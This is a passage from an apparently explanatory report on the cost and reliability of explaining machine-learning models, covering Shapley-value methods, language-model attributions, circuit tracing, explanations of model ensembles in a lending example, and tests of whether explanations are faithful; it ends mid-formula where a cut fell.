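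The first limits are usually too wide to be useful, so the algorithm splits the group into subsets that include a particular feature, such as debt, and subsets that don't. It calculates new limits for each half and keeps splitting the groups that add most to the remaining uncertainty. When the lowest and highest outputs for a group are equal, every subset in it has the same output, so the algorithm doesn't need to split that group further. In the worst case, it has to keep splitting until each group contains a single subset.

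The table gives median times for ten predictions per network, with 100 background rows. "Within 10%" means that every Shapley value is certain to within 10% of the network's output. A dash means that the method ran out of memory or took longer than ten minutes.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Trying every subset | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
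| German credit | 20 | one of 8 units | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | one of 8 units | – | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | three of 64 units | – | 127 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | two of 32 units | – | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | two of 32 units | – | 49 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | two of 32 units | – | 13 s | – |

Trying every subset was faster than Verified SHAP for the 20-feature network, but it ran out of memory at 22 features. Verified SHAP gave exact answers for networks with up to 25 features and useful limits for one with 60. It failed to reach even the 10% level on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, so the number of features is only a rough guide to how long it will take.

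Limits of 10% are narrow enough for some questions but not others. If the loan applicant's estimate is 23%, the limits are 2.3 points either side. Her debt's 8 points could then be as low as 5.7 and her job's 5 points as high as 7.3, so the lender couldn't be sure which mattered more. Limits of 1% would show that her debt did, and they took 19 seconds for the German credit network.

All these networks are tiny by current standards, but size alone may not be the main obstacle. When Boetius and colleagues enlarged the mushroom network from one hidden unit to 32,768, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. They also computed exact values for an image network after dividing a picture of a handwritten digit into 64 squares. The computation took only 34 seconds, despite the 2⁶⁴ possible subsets of squares, because the output was the same for huge numbers of them. This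 test used a single blank baseline, which makes the problem easier.

Verified SHAP is too slow for routine use by a lender that can get an estimate in a fraction of a second. It is more useful for checking the accuracy of the estimates. A single run of KernelSHAP does not show how large its error is, and running it 100 times on the mushroom network, with as many samples as fitted in memory, took 346 seconds. In other tests against exact values, a newer estimator called LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP.

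### What the cheaper methods give up

Sampling makes explanations less certain, by an amount that depends on the number of features. Stiller and colleagues tested several methods on networks that predict physical processes, such as the flow of air or water. Each input was a grid of measurements, with each grid point counted as a feature. For a simple fluid-flow equation, the table shows how closely three methods matched an estimate that used much more computation (300,000 runs of the network). A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

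| Points on the grid | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 256 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.958 | 0.900 |

KernelSHAP was nearly perfect with 64 points and useless with 1,024. In the last row, it had 2,048 runs of the network to estimate 1,024 unknown numbers. The default setting would have allowed 4,096 runs, still only four per unknown. Someone using the default settings on a model with a thousand features may get numbers that are mostly noise, and the software will present them the same way as good ones.

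Integrated gradients performed well here, partly because the outputs of most of these networks were close to a sum of separate effects. When Stiller and colleagues instead asked which of two outcomes each prediction was closer to, much as in a decision to approve or refuse, the method returned only zeros.

The third column belongs to a different approach, which is to train a second network to produce the explanations. FastSHAP, the method that introduced it, draws a random applicant and a random subset S. The second network, called the explainer, proposes a share for each feature, and training reduces

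(v(S) − the sum of the shares of the features in S)²

where v(S) is now measured from the baseline estimate. FastSHAP repeats this for many applicants and subsets, and never needs a correct Shapley value to copy. Once trained, the explainer produces all the shares in one forward pass. Two more passes, through the original network, supply the total that the shares must add up to.

FastSHAP needs every input to have the same layout, as credit files do. OperatorSHAP extends it to grids of different sizes and shapes, such as those formed by sensors placed differently around each object. The table's last column comes from a single explainer that handled all three grids.

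The explainer must first be trained, and Stiller and colleagues found that this was worthwhile only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the task and the method it replaced. This range gives a sense of scale, though the figures for credit files could be quite different. A lender with 100,000 applicants a year that retrains its network every three months would need 25,000 explanations from each explainer, which might or might not be enough to justify the training. Stiller and colleagues accept that few people outside industry will need so many explanations of an unchanged model. The lender would also be explaining one black box with another, and an explainer can be wrong about an unusual applicant with no sign of the error.

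### Language models

With a language model, evaluating each subset requires a full run of a network that may have billions of weights. If each run costs a tenth of a cent, KernelSHAP's 2,088 subsets would cost about $2 for a single explanation of a text with 20 parts. Averaging each subset over 100 background texts would raise the cost to about $209.

The easiest way to save money is to divide the text into fewer parts. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) used FinBERT, a small language model that rates financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), to score the sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter". It scored 0.94, against −0.04 for a neutral version. They varied only three parts of the sentence, so they could calculate exact Shapley values from eight versions of it. The values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".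 For the risk sections of company filings, they treated all the text under a heading as one part. An average filing had five headings and so needed about 32 calls to the model, but this method can't show which sentence under a heading mattered.

Studies that need finer detail require many model calls. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected the answers of five language models. The main experiment used 285 questions with 200 subsets of adjectives for each, which took 57,000 calls per model, and the whole study took about 1,425,000. Other people can reuse the results because they describe each model's general sensitivity to the adjectives, but an explanation of a single answer can't be reused this way.

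Several methods reduce the cost of the calls or the number needed:

- *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) puts the part of the prompt that never changes at the beginning. The software can store its work on that part and process only the ending afresh for each subset.
- Butler (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, makes use of a regularity in language models: when several words matter jointly, smaller groups of the same words usually do too. This cut the number of calls to a tenth of what an earlier method, SPEX, needed.
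- *llmSHAP* (2025) considers a sliding window, which looks at only a few neighbouring parts of the text at a time. This is faster, but the results may no longer have the properties that Shapley values guarantee.

Unlike the credit network, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so v(S) may change from one call to the next. *llmSHAP* describes two ways to deal with this. One is to store the first answer for each subset and reuse it, which saves calls and preserves the Shapley properties but makes the model look more consistent than it is. The other is to call the model several times for each subset, which gives a steadier average but multiplies the cost. Models that reason at length before answering cost even more, because every call includes all the reasoning.

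### Circuit tracing

Attributions show which parts of a prompt mattered, but not what the model did with them. Circuit tracing tries to follow the steps between prompt and answer. In the method *Circuit Tracing* describes, researchers train a more readable component to imitate parts of the model, then replace those parts with it. They then run a prompt and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the component's features influence one another and the answer. These features are patterns of activity inside the model, unlike the input features of a credit file.

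For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", some features respond to text about Texas and others to state capitals. To see from the graph that the model first identified the state and then its capital, a person has to read examples of text that activate each feature, work out what the feature responds to, and group related features under names such as "Texas".

This reading has been the main expense of each explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that it took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of tens of words, and that the result covered only a fraction of the model's computation. At $100 an hour, three hours of a researcher's time would cost $300, as much as 300,000 of the tenth-of-a-cent calls above.

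Researchers have since begun to automate the work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features with less human labour, and *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model both to interpret circuits and to check the interpretations. The latest figures come from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which puts the manual work at one to two hours for a full graph. Their method has GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature from five text examples and then group the descriptions. It costs about $0.05 for a graph cut down to 40–80 features and about $0.60 for one with 585.

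The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as the state, for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. When Patel and colleagues suppressed these groups inside the model, the correct answer became less likely, so the groups helped produce it. They also compared the method's groups with groups people had made for 15 graphs. A language model read the description of a group and had to pick out which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the groups people had made and 81% with the automated ones, when the method used the 50 most influential features. The automated method may have had an advantage because it formed its groups from the same kind of written descriptions that the test used.

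All of this work used Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights and is far smaller than the leading chatbots. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture steps that researchers already knew about. The method also ignores where in the prompt a feature is active and how features influence one another, both of which people take into account.

Even so, the low price lets researchers search for interesting behaviour instead of choosing prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. At five cents each, this would cost about $50, while doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. A second language model picked out ten for people to review, and two of these were interesting. In one, the model being studied continued a sentence about a highway with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water,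 and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

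## What it costs to explain an ensemble of models

The second lender could train five networks instead of one and average their estimates. In a deep ensemble, the networks (called members) share a design and training data but start from different random weights. They therefore make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels out some of these. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which five members did much better than one network, while going beyond ten added little.

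On credit data, an ensemble can be only slightly more accurate than a single network. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured accuracies of 82.0% for single networks and 82.2% for ensembles of ten on a dataset of Taiwanese borrowers. The lender may care more that disagreement among the networks warns it that a prediction may be unreliable. A single network can give a wrong prediction with high confidence for an applicant unlike anyone in its training data, whereas several networks will often disagree about that applicant.

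Suppose four networks each put an applicant's chance of default at 50%. They agree that her case is a toss-up, and more data of the same kind probably wouldn't change that. If two of them say 100% and two say 0%, the average is still 50%, but the networks have learned contradictory rules about people like her, and more data might settle the matter. Thuy and Benoit separate these cases with the formula

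disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 for a certainty. When all four networks say 50%, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. When they split two against two, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

An ensemble of M networks takes M forward passes for each prediction, along with M times the training and memory.

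### Explaining an average

One might expect five networks to be much harder to explain than one, but for feature attributions they only take five times as long. Call the networks f₁ to f_M and their average f̄. The Shapley calculation starts from v(S), the average estimate with only the applicant's features in S filled in. For the ensemble, this is an average over both background borrowers and networks, and the order of averaging makes no difference:

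v̄(S) = (1/M) Σ vₘ(S)

The Shapley formula takes differences between values of v, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up. The weights depend only on the number of features, so they are the same for every network. The ensemble's Shapley values are therefore the averages of the members' values:

φᵢ(f̄) = (1/M) Σ φᵢ(fₘ)

Gradients work the same way, because the gradient of the networks' average output is the average of their gradients. Integrated gradients also has this property, since it averages gradients along a line. The estimates from LIME and KernelSHAP have it too, as long as the software uses the same altered copies of the input for every network and doesn't drop features from the formula it fits.

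Here is how five networks might divide up the applicant's estimate, in percentage points. Each network's average estimate for all borrowers is 12%.

| | Debt | Time in job | Payment record | Everything else | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | +12 | +4 | −4 | +2 | 26% |
| Network 2 | +10 | +6 | −4 | +2 | 26% |
| Network 3 | +8 | +5 | −4 | +2 | 23% |
| Network 4 | +6 | +4 | −4 | +2 | 20% |
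| Network 5 | +4 | +6 | −4 | +2 | 20% |
| Ensemble | +8 | +5 | −4 | +2 | 23% |

The lender can get the bottom row by explaining the averaged estimate, or by explaining each network and averaging the explanations. For the network with 20 features, KernelSHAP took 208,800 forward passes. Explaining five such networks separately takes 5 × 208,800 = 1,044,000 passes, and explaining their average takes the same number because every estimate from the ensemble requires a pass through all five.

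The lender can therefore get all six rows with almost no more computation than one row takes. To explain the average, the software has to compute each network's output anyway. If it stores those outputs before averaging them, it can also fit a separate formula to each network's results.

At the speed of the German credit calculation, a million forward passes take about 0.09 seconds, and the lender can also run the five networks on separate processors. The fivefold increase in passes matters more when each pass is expensive. If one KernelSHAP explanation of a language model's output costs $2, explaining an ensemble of five such models costs $10.

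All the explanations must use the same background borrowers and the same scale. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the lender must explain each network's probability, because averaging explanations of log odds would describe an ensemble that averages log odds.

### Votes and counterfactuals

Some ensembles take a vote instead of averaging their models' outputs, and then the average of the models' explanations can be wrong. Suppose two networks vote to refuse anyone whose debt is over 40% of income, and a third votes to refuse anyone with under five years in the job. An applicant who fails both tests is refused by all three. If the baseline is a borrower who passes both, her debt has a Shapley value of 1 in each of the first two networks, and her time in the job has a value of 1 in the third. The averages are 2/3 for debt and 1/3 for time in the job. But the two networks that use debt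 always form a majority, so her time in the job can't affect the decision, and the correct values are 1 for debt and 0 for time in the job.

The averages of 2/3 and 1/3 correctly explain the share of votes against her. Black and colleagues average explanations this way, but their ensembles decide by vote, so their figures describe the members' support for the winning answer rather than the vote itself. Gradients don't work for a vote or any other yes-or-no decision, but a lender can run KernelSHAP on the vote directly, which again takes 1,044,000 passes for five networks.

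Averaging the counterfactuals for each model doesn't reliably give a counterfactual for the ensemble either. Suppose the lender averages two networks that both put the applicant's risk at 23%. One network's estimate would fall to 20% if she owed $1,000 less, and the other's would fall to 20% if she had two more years in her job. Either change alone would lower the average only to 21.5%, and the lender would still refuse her, so she would need to make both changes in full. Averaging the two counterfactuals gives $500 less debt and one more year in the job, which might not lower either network's estimate.

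The lender therefore has to search for a counterfactual using the averaged estimate from the start. With five members, a search of 1,000 steps takes 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes, and checking the result takes five forward passes. This is five times the computation needed for one network, but the search produces no separate set of explanations as a by-product.

### What the separate explanations add

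The separate rows show how closely the networks agree on each feature. In the table above, the share for debt averages 8 points with a standard deviation of 2.8, and the share for time in the job averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 0.9. All five networks agree on the payment record.

Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, applied this idea to heartbeats and blood tests. They trained ten networks and used each one to score the relevance of every moment in a recording. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each moment, and set the mean to zero wherever the standard deviation was above its average for that patient.

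In one recording of a heart attack, the mean scores highlighted three stretches of the heartbeat. Only one remained after this filtering, a steep early rise that doctors associate with heart attacks. In a patient with an infection after surgery, the filter left a rise in a blood protein around days 12 and 13, which is also a known warning sign. These examples are encouraging, but the filter removes moments of above-average disagreement even when the networks disagree very little, so a stretch can be blank even if the networks mostly agreed on its relevance.

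Wickstrøm and colleagues also made artificial recordings of 250 moments, nine of which they knew were relevant. A single network's ten highest-scored moments included 76.5% of the relevant ones, and the ensemble's included 80.0%. The improvement was larger for agreement between training runs on real heartbeats, where two single networks shared on average 57% of their five most relevant moments and two ensembles shared 82%. The ensembles were hardly any better at detecting heart attacks, so on this dataset they mainly improved the explanations.

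Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, use the separate explanations to find out which features the networks' disagreement comes from. For each pair of features i and j, they calculate the covariance

Cᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σ (φᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ − φ̄ᵢ)(φⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ − φ̄ⱼ)

where φᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ is feature i's share in network m and φ̄ᵢ is its average over the networks. When i and j are the same feature, this is the variance of its share. If all the networks have the same baseline estimate, the entries for all pairs add up to the variance of their estimates for the applicant.

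The five estimates in the table have a variance of 8.0 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 7.2. Debt contributes 8.0 and time in the job contributes 0.8. The pair contributes −0.8 in each order, or −1.6 in total. This contribution is negative because networks that give debt a larger share tend to give time in the job a smaller one. Nearly all the doubt about this applicant therefore concerns her debt, so a developer might look for more past borrowers with debts like hers.

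Networks can also reach the same estimate for different reasons. Suppose debt's shares were 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 and the job's were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Every network would estimate 23%, and the covariances would add up to 8 + 8 − 16 = 0. The lender would see the disagreement only in the explanations.

Bley and colleagues tested their method on seven datasets, using ensembles of ten networks. They removed features in order of their contribution to the disagreement and measured how quickly the disagreement fell. The best version of the method scored 0.269 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.303 for sampled Shapley values of the disagreement. Shapley values did better on one dataset.

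That best version used only each feature's own variance and ignored the pairs. This is easier to show on a chart, but it can mislead. In the example where all five networks predict 23%, it would report contributions of 8 from debt and 8 from the job, even though the estimate has no variance.

Bley and colleagues also showed how a developer might use the method. They trained five networks to classify photographs of faces as male or female, leaving out every photograph of someone wearing glasses. When they gave the networks photographs of people with glasses, the method traced much of the networks' disagreement to the glasses. Further training on the omitted photographs reduced this disagreement and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%.

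The method works poorly with some kinds of attribution. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation on a wine dataset with different random seeds. The feature rankings from different seeds had a correlation of at least 0.97 with integrated gradients, but only about 0.12 with LIME and close to zero with sampled Shapley values. If the software draws new random samples for every network, two identical networks can get different explanations, and the calculation counts this noise as disagreement. Using the same samples for all the networks removes that error, although a new set of samples could still give a different result.

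None of these studies showed the spread to users, and Schiller and colleagues did not evaluate the properties that people would have to judge. The experiments therefore don't show whether a loan officer would make better decisions if she saw "debt: +8, give or take 3" instead of "debt: +8". She could also trust a small spread too much, because the models in an ensemble all learn from the same data. Ten networks trained on the pneumonia records could all score asthma as lowering the risk of death.

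### Explanations that change when the lender retrains

A lender that retrains its network may give the same applicant a different explanation, even if the data and the accuracy are unchanged. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. On the German credit data, they compared the five most important features for each applicant in pairs of networks. The pairs shared 27% of these features on average, only slightly more than the 20% shared by the same network's explanations of different applicants.

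This is an extreme case, because the dataset has only 1,000 people. On the larger Taiwanese dataset, pairs of networks shared 76% of the top five features. The result also depends on the explanation method. Black and colleagues used the gradient at the applicant's own file, and they proved that two networks can make identical decisions about everyone while having completely different gradients almost everywhere. One can construct such a pair by taking any unrelated function and shifting it by a fixed amount, up above zero wherever the original network approves and down below zero wherever it refuses. The shifted function makes the same decisions as the original network but keeps its own slopes.

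Ensembles help because averaging cancels some of the differences between networks. Black and colleagues found that, on average, ensembles roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on key measures. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, report figures for ensembles of only four networks. They used DeepSHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values in neural networks, and counted a feature as shared only if it pushed the estimate in the same direction in both explanations.

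| Dataset | Top five features shared: single networks | Top five features shared: ensembles of four | All five the same: single networks | All five the same: ensembles of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 75% | 84% | 18% | 39% |
| German credit | 68% | 80% | 11% | 27% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 89% | 29% | 54% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 85% | 90% | 39% | 60% |

The lender gets noticeably more stable explanations for four times the computation. But if it gave applicants their five main reasons, at least 40% of them would still get a different list from another ensemble trained in the same way. Larger ensembles give more consistent explanations. With 20 networks and a gradient method, the typical chance of getting the same list on the Give Me Some Credit data was 95%, compared with 50% for single networks.

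The decisions themselves can change too. At least two of 24 networks trained on the German credit data disagreed on 57% of the test applicants. For ordinary ensembles of ten, the figure was 23%. Black and colleagues reduced it to zero in their tests with "selective ensembles", which give no answer unless the majority is large enough to pass a statistical test. At the usual 5% threshold, an ensemble of ten needs a majority of at least nine to one. Ensembles of this size gave no answer for 29% of the German applicants and 4% of the Taiwanese ones. An ensemble of five can never give an answer at this threshold, because five coin flips would all match one time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

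### When voting makes simple models hard to explain

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that an ensemble of decision trees or linear models (weighted sums with a cutoff) is often hard to explain if its members vote, even though each member is much simpler than a neural network. They studied five kinds of explanation, which the first lender's points table can illustrate. The applicant got 0 points for debt, 10 for her job and 30 for her payment record, and needed 50.

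- A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the others are. Her debt and her time in the job are one, because even a perfect payment record brings her only to 40 points. Bassan and colleagues ask how hard it is to check whether a given set is sufficient.
- A minimum sufficient reason is the smallest such set. Here it has two features, since someone with her debt could still reach 50 points with a longer time in the job.
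- A completion count is the share of all combinations of the other features that leave the decision unchanged. With only her debt fixed, 8 of the 9 combinations lead to a refusal.
- A minimum change is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision. For her it is one, either debt or time in the job.
- Shapley values are the fifth kind, here for the decision to approve or refuse and not for the score.

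In the table below, "fast" means the time needed grows manageably as the models get larger, and "hard" means no known method is fast in every case.

| Explanation | One tree | Fixed small number of trees | Any number of trees | One linear model | Several linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | fast | fast | hard | fast | hard from two |
| Minimum change | fast | fast | hard | fast | hard from two |
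| Minimum sufficient reason | hard | hard | even harder | fast | even harder (proved for five) |
| Completion count | fast | fast | hard | hard | hard |
| Shapley values of the decision | fast | fast | hard | hard | hard |

With one linear model, it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient. The software gives every other feature its most favourable value and tests whether the applicant still falls short, as we did with the points table. A second linear model complicates this, because a value that is favourable in one model may be unfavourable in the other.

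Suppose an applicant has a list of yes-or-no features worth different numbers of points. One model votes to refuse if the total is 17 or more, and the other if it is 15 or less. A single vote is enough for a refusal, so the ensemble approves only people with exactly 16 points. To find out whether anything could get the applicant approved, the software has to check whether any combination of features adds up to exactly 16. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete and which Bassan and colleagues use in their proof.

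Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty if there are many of them. Suppose ten trees each check for one suspicious combination of facts, and nine others always vote to refuse. If any of the ten finds its combination, at least ten of the 19 votes, a majority, go against the applicant. Each tree is simple, but together they can express a long list of rules that overlap in complicated ways.

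An ensemble with fewer trees is easier to explain. An applicant reaches one endpoint in each tree, so the software can go through every combination of endpoints. Three trees with eight endpoints each have 8³ = 512 combinations, while 100 such trees have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is still hard with few trees, because it is hard even for one.

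Forming an ensemble of neural networks doesn't change the complexity class of explaining them. The lender can join five networks with a final unit that combines their outputs, which makes one larger network. Explaining a single network is already as hard as these classes allow, so explaining the larger one is in the same class. It could still take five times as much work, because complexity classes describe how fast the work grows with the size of the problem and ignore fixed multiples.

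The proofs also don't contradict the finding that averages are easy to explain. They cover ensembles that turn votes or scores into a decision, whereas the averaging rule applies to the scores themselves. If an ensemble adds up the scores of 500 trees, the software can quickly calculate Shapley values for each tree and add them up. The calculation becomes hard only when the lender wants exact Shapley values for the decision based on the total score. Those are hard to calculate even for a single linear model, though its score is trivial to explain.

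Bassan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a computer can produce explanations for it efficiently, whether or not a person can read the model. By their definition, a linear model isn't interpretable when the explanation consists of Shapley values for its decisions, even though a person can read its weights.

### Why a bagged EBM is still a glass box

The last step in fitting an EBM averages several models trained on different samples of the data. This step, known as bagging, makes the EBM itself an ensemble. It stays readable because it averages scores and doesn't take a vote. If each linear model has weights wₘ and a constant bₘ, their average is

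(1/M) Σ (wₘ·x + bₘ) = w̄·x + b̄

which is one linear model with averaged weights. Bassan and colleagues say that their results extend to ensembles that average outputs, but they can't apply to averages like this one.

The same algebra works for additive models. If one EBM adds 0.8 to the log odds for a debt of 42% of income and another adds 1.0, the averaged model adds 0.9. The software can average every curve this way and discard the originals. The result has one curve per feature, and a prediction takes no more look-ups than with a single EBM. If the models include different pairs of features, the average has to include all of them, which makes it longer to read.

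The lender can also keep the original curves to see how much they vary. If the curves are close together for debts under 60% of income but spread out above that, a reader of the average curve knows to be careful with its upper end. This variation gives much the same information as the spread across a deep ensemble, without any forward passes.

All this depends on averaging the log odds. Suppose two EBMs give an applicant log odds of −2 and 0, or probabilities of 12% and 50%. Averaging the log odds gives −1, or 27%, while averaging the probabilities gives 31%. A single set of curves generally can't reproduce the averaged probabilities, so anyone who wants to follow the calculation has to read both models. A vote among EBMs has the same drawback.

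### Cheaper substitutes

A lender that wants the benefits of a deep ensemble without the extra computation can use distillation, which trains one new network to imitate the ensemble's averaged estimates. Explaining the new network with KernelSHAP again takes 208,800 passes. But the new network gives only one estimate, so the lender can no longer see disagreement between members, and it may lose some of the ensemble's accuracy. The lender also has to make its decisions with the new network, because if it explains the new network but keeps deciding with the ensemble, Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies. Ley and colleagues suggest studying how distillation affects the stability of explanations, but they didn't test it.

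Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network but still produces outputs that disagree. For each prediction, it runs the network several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. Schiller and colleagues used it because deep ensembles required too much computation. It saves training time and memory, but ten runs still take ten forward passes, so explaining them takes as much computation as explaining ten networks. Because all the runs share one set of trained weights, the spread between them doesn't directly measure how the explanation would have changed if training had started from different weights, the source of the instability that Black and colleagues measured.

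Ley and colleagues reduced the number of networks the lender has to train by making slightly altered copies of each one and by finding other accurate networks "between" two trained ones. On the home equity data, two trained networks expanded this way gave explanations about as stable as those from an ordinary ensemble of 12. The lender still has to run all the extra networks for every explanation, so the method only reduces the computation needed for training.

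A batch ensemble can reduce both costs. Its members share one large set of weights, and each member has its own small set of multipliers that adjust them. Thuy and Benoit found that, on images of industrial parts, batch ensembles matched deep ensembles in accuracy and in measuring uncertainty, and used considerably less training time, running time and memory. The software still has to process a copy of the input for each member, but it can process all the copies in a single batch. Thuy and Benoit didn't test the explanations, and those from members that share most of their weights might agree more often than those from independently trained networks.

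## Whether an explanation matches what the model does

Two retrained networks can have different explanations that are both correct, because each describes its own network. Checking whether an explanation is correct for a particular network is hard because nobody has a correct explanation to compare it with. Researchers therefore alter the network or the input and see whether the explanation responds as a correct one would, or they test the explanation method on a model they already understand.

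### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a saliency map that shows what the network learned should change completely. They also trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with the originals.

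Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed, and their maps hardly changed when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. People can't judge these maps by eye, because an outlined bird looks like good evidence that the network recognised the bird. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, its maps still showed the bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

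A failed test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites later research that found some similarity scores stay high because the structure of the photograph survives the scrambling. But the test still identifies suspicious methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network, and the maps from a recent method called SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order as before.

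*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. A program that turned a model's weights into a meaningless ranking of features would pass them, because its ranking would change whenever the weights did.

### Removing the important features

In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how quickly the prediction changes. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the same features back. Both tests need a substitute for missing features, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of substitute strongly affects which explanation method scores best. If researchers paint part of a photograph grey, the network may react to the grey patch itself, because its training images had no such patches. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a definition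 of faithfulness that allows only alterations the model has been trained to handle.

Reasonable tests can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, a conflict that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines. Suppose a network refuses anyone with both high debt and a short time in the job, and anyone with both missed payments and low savings. An applicant has all four problems. One explanation names her debt and short time in the job, and another names her debt and missed payments.

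Two sensible tests give different results here because they measure different things. If researchers keep the named features as they are and give her good values for everything else, the debt-and-job explanation scores higher, because those two features are enough for a refusal. If they improve the named features and leave the others alone, the debt-and-payments explanation scores higher, because only that change gets her approved.

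Recent scores for faithfulness are well above chance but well below perfect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored how faithfully SHAP ranked features, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The average was about 0.62 for models of Californian house prices, but scores were only about 0.3 for a dataset of 11 correlated chemical measurements. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 patterns of activity inside a language model, then changed each pattern and measured the effect. The scores had a correlation of less than 0.3 with the size of the effects and no reliable relationship with their direction.

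The remaining test is to explain a model whose workings are known and compare the explanation with them. LIME recovers the weights of a linear model, and SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model, apart from a constant. These results suggest that the software works, but linear and additive models are the ones that least need a separate explanation.

### When methods disagree

A lender that wants to trust whatever several explanation methods agree on may find that they often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that used seven features about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in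 roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient describes how a small change to the applicant's debt would affect the model's output, while a Shapley value compares her with other borrowers, and both can be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement means little unless the methods use the same baseline and measure the same quantity. But a single method can give different explanations when someone changes its settings, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes for a model that detects floods in radar images.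 The user has to know what each number measures, and a chart of feature attributions rarely includes that.

### Why an attribution can't predict the effect of a change

Suppose a network uses only the applicant's debt. Her estimate is 23% and the average is 12%, so debt's Shapley value is the whole 11-point gap. That value would be the same whether paying off $1,000 lowered her estimate to 20% or raised it to 25%, so the attribution doesn't show which of these networks the lender has.

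Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that adding features doesn't solve the problem. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. First, the features' shares add up to the gap between the estimate and its baseline. Second, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone.

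The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- Some of the baseline cases lie outside the range of values that the user is asking about. For debts within $2,000 of the applicant's, this means that some background borrowers owe much more or much less.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't.

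The proof bends the model where the user isn't looking. Changing the estimates for borrowers with very different debts moves the average, and so changes the applicant's attribution, without affecting anything near her. For any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, there are therefore two networks, one with each behaviour, that have identical attributions. Whatever rule the user applies to the attributions,

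specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

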